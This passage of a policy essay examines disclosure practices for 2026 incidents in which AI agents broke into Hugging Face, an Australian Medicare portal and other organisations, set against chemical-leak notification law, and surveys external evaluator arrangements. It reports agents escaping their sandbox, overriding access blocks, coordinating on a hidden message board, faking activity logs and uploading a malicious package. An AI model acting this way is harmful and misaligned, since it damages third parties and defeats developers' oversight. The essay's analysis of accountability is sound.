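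Journalists do pass on some bad news. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* treated the model's reduced monitorability as more consequential than its performance gains. The day after launch, Patience (2026) put the same finding in the opening paragraph of *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, an analysis for the research firm Futurum. OpenAI had made the finding easy to report by including it among the seven points of its overview.

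Coverage of Opus 5.5 was more reassuring. Exame, Mynavi News and Help Net Security all reported that the model tried to get round its limits about 85 percent less often than two earlier Claude models. Help Net Security, which writes for people who defend computer networks, didn't mention that without its extra safeguards the model had refused malicious requests at the lowest rate. That finding is in the card's executive summary, so a reporter didn't need to search hundreds of pages for it. These stories suggest that the company's choice of headline findings strongly influences what reaches people in other countries, though they are too few to establish a pattern.

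Investors face a different problem, because AI companies don't report in a common measure. Companies that report to the Toxics Release Inventory do so in pounds, so anyone can rank them. Anthropic and OpenAI each use their own tests and labels, and a reader can't tell whether "CB-1" at one company is better or worse than "Critical" at the other, or whether the comparison makes sense. OpenAI also cautions that scores in its older cards are generally not comparable with its latest results. An investor or journalist can spot an alarming sentence but will struggle to show that one company is doing worse than its rivals.

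Customers can stop paying, but their interests may differ from the public's. Opus 5.5 refused malicious security requests least often, but it also helped most often with legitimate and dual-use ones. A software company tired of refusals could see that as a reason to buy it. The patient in Kenya, who gets nothing from the extra help, would probably prefer a model that refused more.

Independent researchers and watchdogs are more likely to take the public's side. They compare versions of frameworks and system cards, notice a missing word and ask why a chart has disappeared. Free publication helps them greatly and lets a group in Nairobi do this work as well as one in San Francisco. But a company doesn't have to answer when they ask about a result it has withheld.

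## Who was told about the AI break-ins of 2026, and when

In 2026, models from at least four developers got into other organisations' computers, mostly during training or testing. System cards describe what a model might do, but the people affected needed more urgent facts, such as what the model had reached and what to do next. A US factory that leaks chlorine must notify local emergency officials immediately, but AI developers had no comparable duty to tell the American public, so each company largely decided for itself whom to tell and when.

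### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over the weekend of 11 July. The dates below come mainly from two accounts that OpenAI published on the same day in August, a technical report and the shorter *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | What happened | Who learned of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | Agents communicated with one another and reached the internet without permission | One team inside OpenAI |
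| 27 June | A security alert led staff to a hacking test, which they allowed to continue | OpenAI's on-call responders |
| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken over an internal software service | OpenAI's security staff; the software's maker heard about the flaw the next day |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, within days |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in | The public; Hugging Face had also told the police |
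| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected | Nobody yet knew the agents were OpenAI's |
| 19 July | A new alert reached OpenAI | OpenAI's security staff |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack | Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced its part in the attack | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published reports | The public |

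OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection and told the public a day later. That speed compares well with the chemical rule.

Most of OpenAI's delay came before that. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the 5 July incident didn't know about the agents' message board or understand its significance, although another team had seen activity on it in May. The company concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

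Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out. In his November lawsuit, the Attorney General of California alleges that OpenAI claims to have learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to OpenAI's report, the company found out from its own alert on 19 July. The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because when OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, Hugging Face replied that one of OpenAI's server names had turned up in its own investigation.

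The most useful notice for ordinary users came from Hugging Face, the victim. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advised them to replace their access tokens, which work like passwords for software, and to check their accounts for recent activity. The company gave an address for questions and promised to contact affected people directly. It had also checked its published software packages and reported that they were clean, so people who had installed them didn't need to remove them. The notice was quite close to a Seveso leaflet, except that it came after the incident. Because it was a blog post, it reached only people who happened to look, and one reader asked in the comments whether there was a feed that would notify people of future incidents.

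OpenAI's announcement (OpenAI, 2026) was aimed more at security professionals. It explained what the models had done and encouraged defenders to apply for access to OpenAI's tools. A week later, the company added that its agents had also used four accounts on four other services during the attack, and that it was notifying the owners of those services. It would then be up to the services whether to tell the account holders.

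Earlier information from OpenAI would have helped Hugging Face. Its investigators had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions without knowing which model was behind them. When they submitted the logs to commercial AI models, safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a victim studying an attack from someone planning one. The investigators had to use GLM-5.2 instead, a model they could run on their own computers. OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to its programme for trusted defenders only after the two companies had made the connection.

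The public learned far more from the August reports, but the reports don't settle whether OpenAI should have warned anyone earlier. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, gives the period as 26 June to 13 July. Neither period includes the signs in May. Mission Local also reports that the researchers agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI had handled the incident.

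### Why California received no report

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's emergency office, told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The attack caused no deaths, injuries or damage on a huge scale, so it could count as a critical safety incident only under the law's category for models that deceive their developers.

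Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, check whether the attack fits each part of this category. The first part requires the model to use "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer". Writing in July, they couldn't tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR has since found that agents faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. This makes deception much easier to argue, though a lawyer would still ask whether the agents were trying to deceive the developer or someone else.

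The deception also has to occur outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking in a sealed environment, not to find out whether the models would deceive it and attack a real company. This condition is therefore arguably met, as Arnold and Llerena also think. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but that seems too broad.

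The hardest condition is that the incident must show "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena doubt that it did, because an attack with no injuries and limited financial harm falls far short of the mass casualties or billion-dollar losses that the law addresses. But the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes models that carry out cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight or evade their developer's control, and OpenAI's agents had done both on a smaller scale. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". It would be awkward for the company to argue that the attack revealed no material increase in risk.

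Snow's answer was defensible given what the public knew on 10 August, but it looks doubtful after the reports of 26 August. The emergency office later told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. That is true, but it doesn't explain why this one didn't have to be reported.

Arnold and Llerena mainly object to the order of events the law assumes. A company must determine whether its model was deceptive and whether catastrophic risk has increased before it knows if it must report, but officials want the report partly so they can answer those questions. New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same words, so New York's shorter deadline wouldn't have helped.

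Even a clear duty to report would have done little for the public in this case. A fifteen-day deadline, counted from OpenAI's discovery on 20 July, would have fallen on 4 August, two weeks after the company voluntarily announced its involvement, and the report would have been confidential. The duty would matter more for an incident that a company preferred not to disclose. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

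### What OpenAI and the law's author wanted changed

On 3 August, the victim's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called for a law forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. OpenAI asked California to toughen the state's AI law 18 days later, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for "potential serious incidents". It defined these as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and "compromise the third party's confidential information", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It also wanted the law to require stronger protections against models that try to get round a developer's internal security.

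This would be an improvement, because SB 53 has few provisions on models that a company is still training. But the proposed wording covers monitoring and doesn't require the company to tell the victim what it finds. The definition of a serious incident may also be too narrow. In September, Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May. An agent could take over a public website without touching any confidential information, and that might not count under OpenAI's wording.

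State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face attack. He told KQED that he still considered SB 53 strong but that the work wasn't finished. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that in early September, he and the lawmakers who wrote the New York and Illinois laws asked AI companies to negotiate a shared agreement on the pace of development, with independent checks. They said this was no replacement for legislation. Such a pact might prevent some break-ins, but someone would still need to notify the victims of any that occurred.

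Arnold and Llerena's proposal comes closer to what a victim needs. It would make companies report the theft of a model or a loss of control even when nobody has been hurt. If a full report would interfere with stopping an attack, a company could send a simple notice first and the details later. The proposal would also let governments pass information to vulnerable companies and the public. The faster reports that California officials proposed in November would still go to the state government, which doesn't help a company in Sydney.

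### The Medicare portal

On 18 June, more than three weeks before the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending got into non-public files on an Australian government website. The site publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the portal had blocks that denied the agent access, but it "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.

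The Australian government didn't notice when OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June 2026. OpenAI found the activity in mid-August, when it reviewed older training and testing records because of the Hugging Face attack. It didn't tell Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, until 10 September. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on Guardian reporting, describes the notification as a five-paragraph email to a public inbox.

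The Australian side was then slow to act as well. Staff checked the inbox once a day and read the email on 11 September. Services Australia informed the national cyber agency on 15 September. It contacted the responsible minister in the week of 14 September, and the prime minister's office heard that weekend. Services Australia first asked OpenAI for more details on 22 September. Albanese told the public on 23 September, speaking in New York. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) carried the story the next morning, Australian time.

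OpenAI has said that it wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account, and that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Wanting to finish an investigation first is a common and understandable reason for delay, since early findings are often wrong. But American chemical law deals with the same problem by requiring an immediate notice and a written follow-up, and OpenAI could have done the same.

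### What an Australian patient could expect to hear

OpenAI had no duty to tell a patient in Sydney about the break-in. SB 53 didn't create one, and OpenAI didn't hold her medical records or have any other relationship with her that would have created one.

The Australian government might have owed the patient a notice. Australia's privacy law requires organisations, including federal agencies, to tell people when a breach of their personal information is likely to cause them serious harm. But Defence Minister Richard Marles said the portal held only aggregate figures, without medical histories or bank details, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал портал австралийской системы здравоохранения Medicare*. OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. If both are right, nobody had to notify the patient, and she didn't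 need to do anything.

A breach notice helps when the people who receive it can act on it. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) lists an earlier Australian breach, the theft in late July of card and bank details from about 900,000 customers of the energy company Origin. Those customers could cancel a card or watch their accounts, but a Medicare patient can't do anything with the news that an agent has read some unpublished spending files.

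The patient might still reasonably want to know. Albanese said three other government health websites might have been affected, though investigators hadn't confirmed it. The patient also pays for the systems that failed to detect the agent, and she votes. Pressure and participation are both purposes of a right to know, but a privacy law that covers only harmful leaks of personal data serves neither.

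She was also lucky that the agent didn't reach patient records on 18 June. If it had, nobody could have warned her until OpenAI found the break-in about eight weeks later, and she would probably have waited another month or more. The privacy law requires the organisation that holds the data to act, but Services Australia couldn't act on a break-in it hadn't noticed. Chemical law puts the duty to notify on the company whose chemical escaped, whereas in these AI cases the legal duties fell mostly on the organisations that were broken into.

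### Counting the days

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Chemical leak under the 1986 US law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clock starts | 11 July, first day of the attack | 18 June | When the chemical escapes |
| Developer or factory discovers it | 9 days | About 58 days | No set time |
| Victim hears from the developer or factory | 9 days | 84 days | Local officials warn residents |
| Government hears | Within 5 days, from the victim | 84 days | Immediately after discovery |
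| Public hears | 5 days for the attack, 10 for OpenAI's role | 97 days | From local officials; the written follow-up is public |

For other developers, the known delays between break-in and public disclosure lasted months. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). If the first break-in was in April, the public heard between 91 and 120 days later. A Google model got into the systems of three companies during tests in May, and Google confirmed this in September, at least 93 days later. Some victims may have heard privately before the public did.

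The delays compare less badly with chemical law than their total lengths suggest, because an immediate-notice rule applies only once a company knows what has happened. Such a rule would not have changed when Hugging Face heard from OpenAI. It would have brought the Medicare notice forward by about 26 of the 84 days, since the other 58 passed before OpenAI noticed anything. A chlorine leak usually sets off an alarm or makes someone cough, but a company may have to search millions of records to find out what its agents did in June. OpenAI's proposal for compulsory monitoring therefore addresses the time before discovery, which was the longer part of the delay, although it includes no duty to notify.

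Faster detection and a phone call might have stopped the Hugging Face attack. On 10 July, the day before it began, an agent gathered 14 working Hugging Face credentials that were already exposed online. If warned that day, Hugging Face could have cancelled them, and their owners could have checked what else the same passwords or tokens opened. The agents might have found another way in, but they would have had to start again.

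A delay of days also matters when a software package is malicious. One of Anthropic's models uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python code, and Anadolu reports that the package ran on 15 systems. A prompt warning that named the package could have let the people responsible for those systems remove it and look for damage. Such a warning would be useful in any country, because anyone can download from PyPI.

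Some information should stay private at first. OpenAI told the maker of its internal software about the flaw on 6 July, the day after finding the takeover. Publishing the details before the maker had a fix would have helped attackers find other companies that used the same product. This is a reason to control who hears first, but it can't justify keeping the news from an organisation whose systems an agent has already entered.

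People also stop reading public warnings when there are too many. According to the California complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If every case had produced a public alert, most people would soon have ignored them, as Americans did with the colour-coded terrorism warnings. Notifying each victim directly and keeping a public list for everyone else would avoid most of this problem. Many of the cases may have affected nobody outside the company, but outsiders currently can't tell which ones affected anyone. When Bonta's office announced the lawsuit, it asked anyone with relevant information to come forward, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

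In his complaint, Bonta objects more broadly to relying on notice, arguing that the public shouldn't have to bear the cost of protecting itself from an AI company's unsafe experiments. This is fair, and it applies to chemical plants too, where residents would rather have a tank that doesn't leak than good information about leaks. But once an agent has broken in, the victim has to change the passwords no matter who is to blame, and the harm grows each day the victim isn't told.

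Australia's prime minister could complain to OpenAI's chief executive in person, and he did so on the day he told the public. If an agent had entered the network of the hospital in Kenya, the hospital might have received the same sort of email in a general inbox, but it would have had much less chance of getting its questions answered.

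## Outside evaluators who test and read on the public's behalf

An outside evaluator is a public institute, non-profit or auditor that tests a developer's models or checks its claims. By reading the company's records and questioning its staff, it might get answers that a hospital in Kenya can't. If it can then report publicly, people anywhere could learn how serious a danger is without seeing details that would help an attacker.

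The chemical rules contain rougher versions of this idea. American reading rooms let residents see restricted files themselves, and local planning committees receive inventories on behalf of a district. A resident who finds the figure of three miles in a reading room knows what it means, but few people could make sense of a model's training records even if a company handed them over. An AI evaluator therefore has to supply expertise as well as access.

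In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic argues that evaluators let it keep some information secret and still be accountable. It wants to answer publicly for its decisions, but some relevant information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It therefore plans to show evaluators much more than the public sees and have them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

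One team can also examine several companies. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). This kind of access can cover models used only internally, which California's publication rules exempt.

Evaluators have traditionally tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late, because a model can do serious damage inside the company before release. It adds that much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, not just on the model. Apollo says pre-release testing couldn't have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier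 in development. It wants "embedded" evaluators, who work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee.

### A British test that stopped one step short

The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the British government. Taxpayers fund it, and it answers to ministers and through them to Parliament. It has no legal power to demand access to a model, so it works on terms it negotiates with each developer.

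Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in 2026, the institute tested the model's hacking skills and the safeguards around them. In six hours, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to answer requests its safeguards should block. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and its own outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked every verified serious jailbreak for hacking. But the institute couldn't properly test that version, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's claim that the repair worked.

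The test was still worth doing. If OpenAI's repair worked, it also protected people in countries whose governments have no such institute, even if they never heard of the jailbreak. Publication also showed outsiders which check was missing. But the institute couldn't make OpenAI wait for a second test. By contrast, under the Seveso III Directive, authorities must stop a plant from operating if its safety measures are seriously deficient.

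### How METR's terms changed

METR does the most extensive published work of this kind. Donations fund it, and METR says in *Featured Research*, a list of its company reviews, that it takes no payment for them. Companies do give METR access to their models and let it use them for free.

In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of the sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic also sent METR a revised text, and METR expected the public version to be updated to match its content. If Anthropic did so, METR's private review would have led to a fuller public report.

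Two months later, METR (2026) publicly concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey was weak evidence because of its sample size and question framing, and because people answer such surveys unreliably. An outsider could have guessed at some of these faults, but METR could also draw on unpublished material. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that material out of the public report, whereas under the Seveso rules the authority decides whether such omissions are justified.

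The companies also had considerable power over what METR published. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. Anthropic had the right to veto the review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR published in October. Anthropic didn't use the veto or redact anything, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments. But a reviewer who knows about a veto may soften a criticism in advance, even if the company never uses it.

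Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September to bring evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same. Negotiations followed over who would control the results. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms Anthropic announced on 15 October. Six METR employees have desks, company hardware and about the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents or its practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may publicly question these redactions without revealing what they cover.

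### What readers have to take on trust

On 5 November, METR published the results of an investigation that began before those terms and was separate from the embedded work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addresses whether Anthropic is using AI to build better AI faster, which could leave everyone else less time to prepare for dangerous models.

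METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The same amount of progress that used to take twelve months would then take:

- **At 1.3 times the old pace:** 12 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 9 months.
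- **At twice the old pace:** 12 ÷ 2 = 6 months.
- **At three times the old pace:** 12 ÷ 3 = 4 months.

METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to the use of AI, though it was very unsure of that number too. The finding was awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive had just called for the industry to slow down. Anthropic let METR publish it anyway, which is good evidence that an evaluator can publish an unwelcome conclusion.

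Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, and METR acknowledged that the public would have to trust its judgment more than is ideal. METR was at least able to disclose the redactions and include a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" to go faster (quoted in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). The second reason is respectable, because a faster race would increase the danger METR was investigating. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and readers can't tell how much was redacted for each reason.

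Cotra (2026) had objected to this kind of arrangement six weeks earlier, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Accountants can audit a company because settled rules define what its accounts should look like. Researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Evaluators therefore have to use their judgment, and other researchers can't correct that judgment or build standards from it without seeing the evidence.

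I think Cotra is right about a case like this one. When an official tells a public meeting that chlorine could travel three miles, anyone with EPA's published tables can check the figure. Nobody outside can redo METR's estimate, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have chosen a different one. Her objection is weaker when an evaluator reports something simpler, such as a jailbreak that took six hours to find.

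An evaluator's report can also arrive late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. METR published the review in November, 113 days after that date.

Giving secrets to a small organisation creates another place to steal them from. METR (2026) sorts what it knows into six levels of confidentiality, and its staff refer to unreleased models by codename. Even so, it disclosed two security incidents from the spring. Attackers stole a key that let them use public models at METR's expense, and later someone tried to reach internal data through a part of its system that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information, but it called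 both incidents near-misses. The risk would grow if every government wanted its own evaluator inside every developer.

### The assessors OpenAI let in

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Altman had promised "employee-like access", but Transluce, a non-profit research lab, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its own access is not comparable to that.

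Transluce will spend six weeks at OpenAI, starting in early December, examining whether the company's tests would catch a model that deceives or manipulates people. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and any further access they request. OpenAI can also ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Apollo is right that some of the worst risks arise before release, this limit on publishing keeps information from the public that it badly needs.

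Transluce's full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That is better than leaving them with the managers whose work Transluce examined, since the committee is meant to oversee those managers. But the committee's members are still part of OpenAI's governing body, and outsiders won't know what they did with the findings unless they choose to explain.

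Apollo has a team of six for four months. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* by Mowshowitz, OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

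An employee who has noticed a problem might reasonably keep quiet under that rule. In October, OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them said publicly that they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, the remaining employees have seen that talking to an evaluator can put their jobs at risk.

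| Evaluator | What it examines | Control over publication | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | METR publishes; Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Embedded since October |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Anthropic must approve | Published a pilot review of the previous report |
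| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer | Apollo publishes two reports; OpenAI can request redactions and must attest to some staff evidence | Due to finish around March 2027 |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Transluce publishes; OpenAI can request redactions; nothing on internal-only models | Just starting |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Plans to publish, but mainly reports to OpenAI's researchers | Announced in November |

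METR's new work at OpenAI covers the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. OpenAI concedes that this is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. Mowshowitz welcomes all four projects but points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. That was the issue in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, so another dispute like it would probably also end inconclusively.

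Mother Jones, in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate. OpenAI replied to such criticism that there are no agreed standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also lets assessors ask to speak to more employees. Six weeks is reasonable for a pilot but falls well short of what Altman promised.

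The assessors' best protection is the right to describe the restrictions on their work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency", and Transluce intends to list what it requested and what OpenAI refused. A refusal then embarrasses the company somewhat. The public still doesn't get the information, but journalists and legislators know what to demand.

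### Auditors required by law or promised at the White House

Voluntary access can end whenever a company wants it to. On 29 September, President Trump presented an accord in which leading AI companies agreed to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". OpenAI has cited the accord as a reason for its November agreements, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But the accord is also voluntary, and its wording lets each company decide who counts as independent and how much the evaluator sees. METR's arrangement at Anthropic, where it has desks, and a much less thorough review elsewhere could both satisfy it.

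Illinois goes further by requiring yearly audits from 2028, so a developer there won't be able to skip one after a bad year. But the auditor checks whether a company followed its own policies, so vague policies should make the audit easy to pass. The company will presumably also choose and pay the auditor, as companies do with their accountants.

Two California bills deal with who may do such work. AB 1405 provides for a public register of AI auditors, so that outsiders can see who they are and report misconduct. SB 813 provides for independent verification organisations, private bodies that the state would approve to check developers. An early version offered developers that passed the check some protection in lawsuits over injuries and damage. That protection would give companies a strong reason to volunteer, but also to pick the most lenient verifier, and it would make it harder for injured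 people to win compensation. No audit of a frontier developer under either bill seems to have appeared by December 2026.

*Trust but Verify*, by Ziosi and others, accepts that California has to strengthen its system for evaluating AI companies, and calls for government bodies to verify the companies' claims. Government verification would answer the objection about voluntary access better than any of the embedded schemes, if the state can hire people who understand the models.

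### Who pays, and who gets invited back

Evaluators may also become too close to the companies they examine, which economists call capture. Anthropic agrees that an evaluator shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. Yet it will pay Accenture, a consulting firm whose AI business, Faculty, is one of Anthropic's evaluators, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators published an open letter arguing that an embedded evaluator shouldn't have other significant business with the developer.

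Accenture as a whole is too large to depend on one client, as Anthropic could point out, but the partners responsible for the joint business might still dislike a damaging report.

Donations remove the fee, but METR still needs developers to invite it, and an evaluator that embarrasses one company may not get access to the next. Its record is fairly reassuring. It criticised Anthropic's February report in May, and Anthropic gave it much more access in October. But Anthropic wants to be known for safety, so this doesn't show how a company less interested in that reputation would treat a critic.

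The field is also small. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. None of this shows bias, and a state that excluded everyone with connections to a developer would struggle to find anyone competent. These connections are a good reason to publish who works where, as the report does, and to have more than one evaluator look at the same evidence.

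### Answering to people abroad

Even an honest, well-funded evaluator with full access answers to somebody. The British institute answers to British ministers, and METR to its board and donors. An Illinois auditor answers to its client and is bound by state law, and Transluce gives its unredacted findings to OpenAI's board. The patient in Kenya can't dismiss any of these people, and none of them has to answer her hospital's questions. If the British institute found a flaw that threatened hospitals everywhere and could warn only some of them before attackers learned of it, its ministers would probably expect it to warn British hospitals first.

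The usual reply is that she benefits anyway, and it is a serious one as long as her interests match those of the people the evaluator serves. She can read METR's reports as freely as a Californian can, and if British testers find a jailbreak before release and the developer fixes it, nobody can use it against her hospital. METR also passes on its skills by working with the British institute and giving technical help to the European AI Office. But interests may differ over which dangers to test first. British officials have good reason to study attacks on British power stations, and less reason to check whether a model's safeguards work in Swahili.

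The International AI Safety Report comes closest to an assessment that many countries share. The British government started it after the first global AI summit in 2023, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. About thirty countries, the European Union and the United Nations named people to its advisory panel. Kenya was one of the countries, so the patient's government had a small part in the report. It gives officials who lack their own experts a summary of the scientific evidence on what advanced AI can do, its risks and how well safeguards work.

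But its writers don't test models for the report or read companies' private files. They rely mostly on what developers, evaluators and academics have published, so they can't see the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment. A yearly summary also comes too late for a hospital that needs to patch its software this week. They have the widest mandate but the least access. The six METR employees with desks at Anthropic are there because Anthropic invited them.
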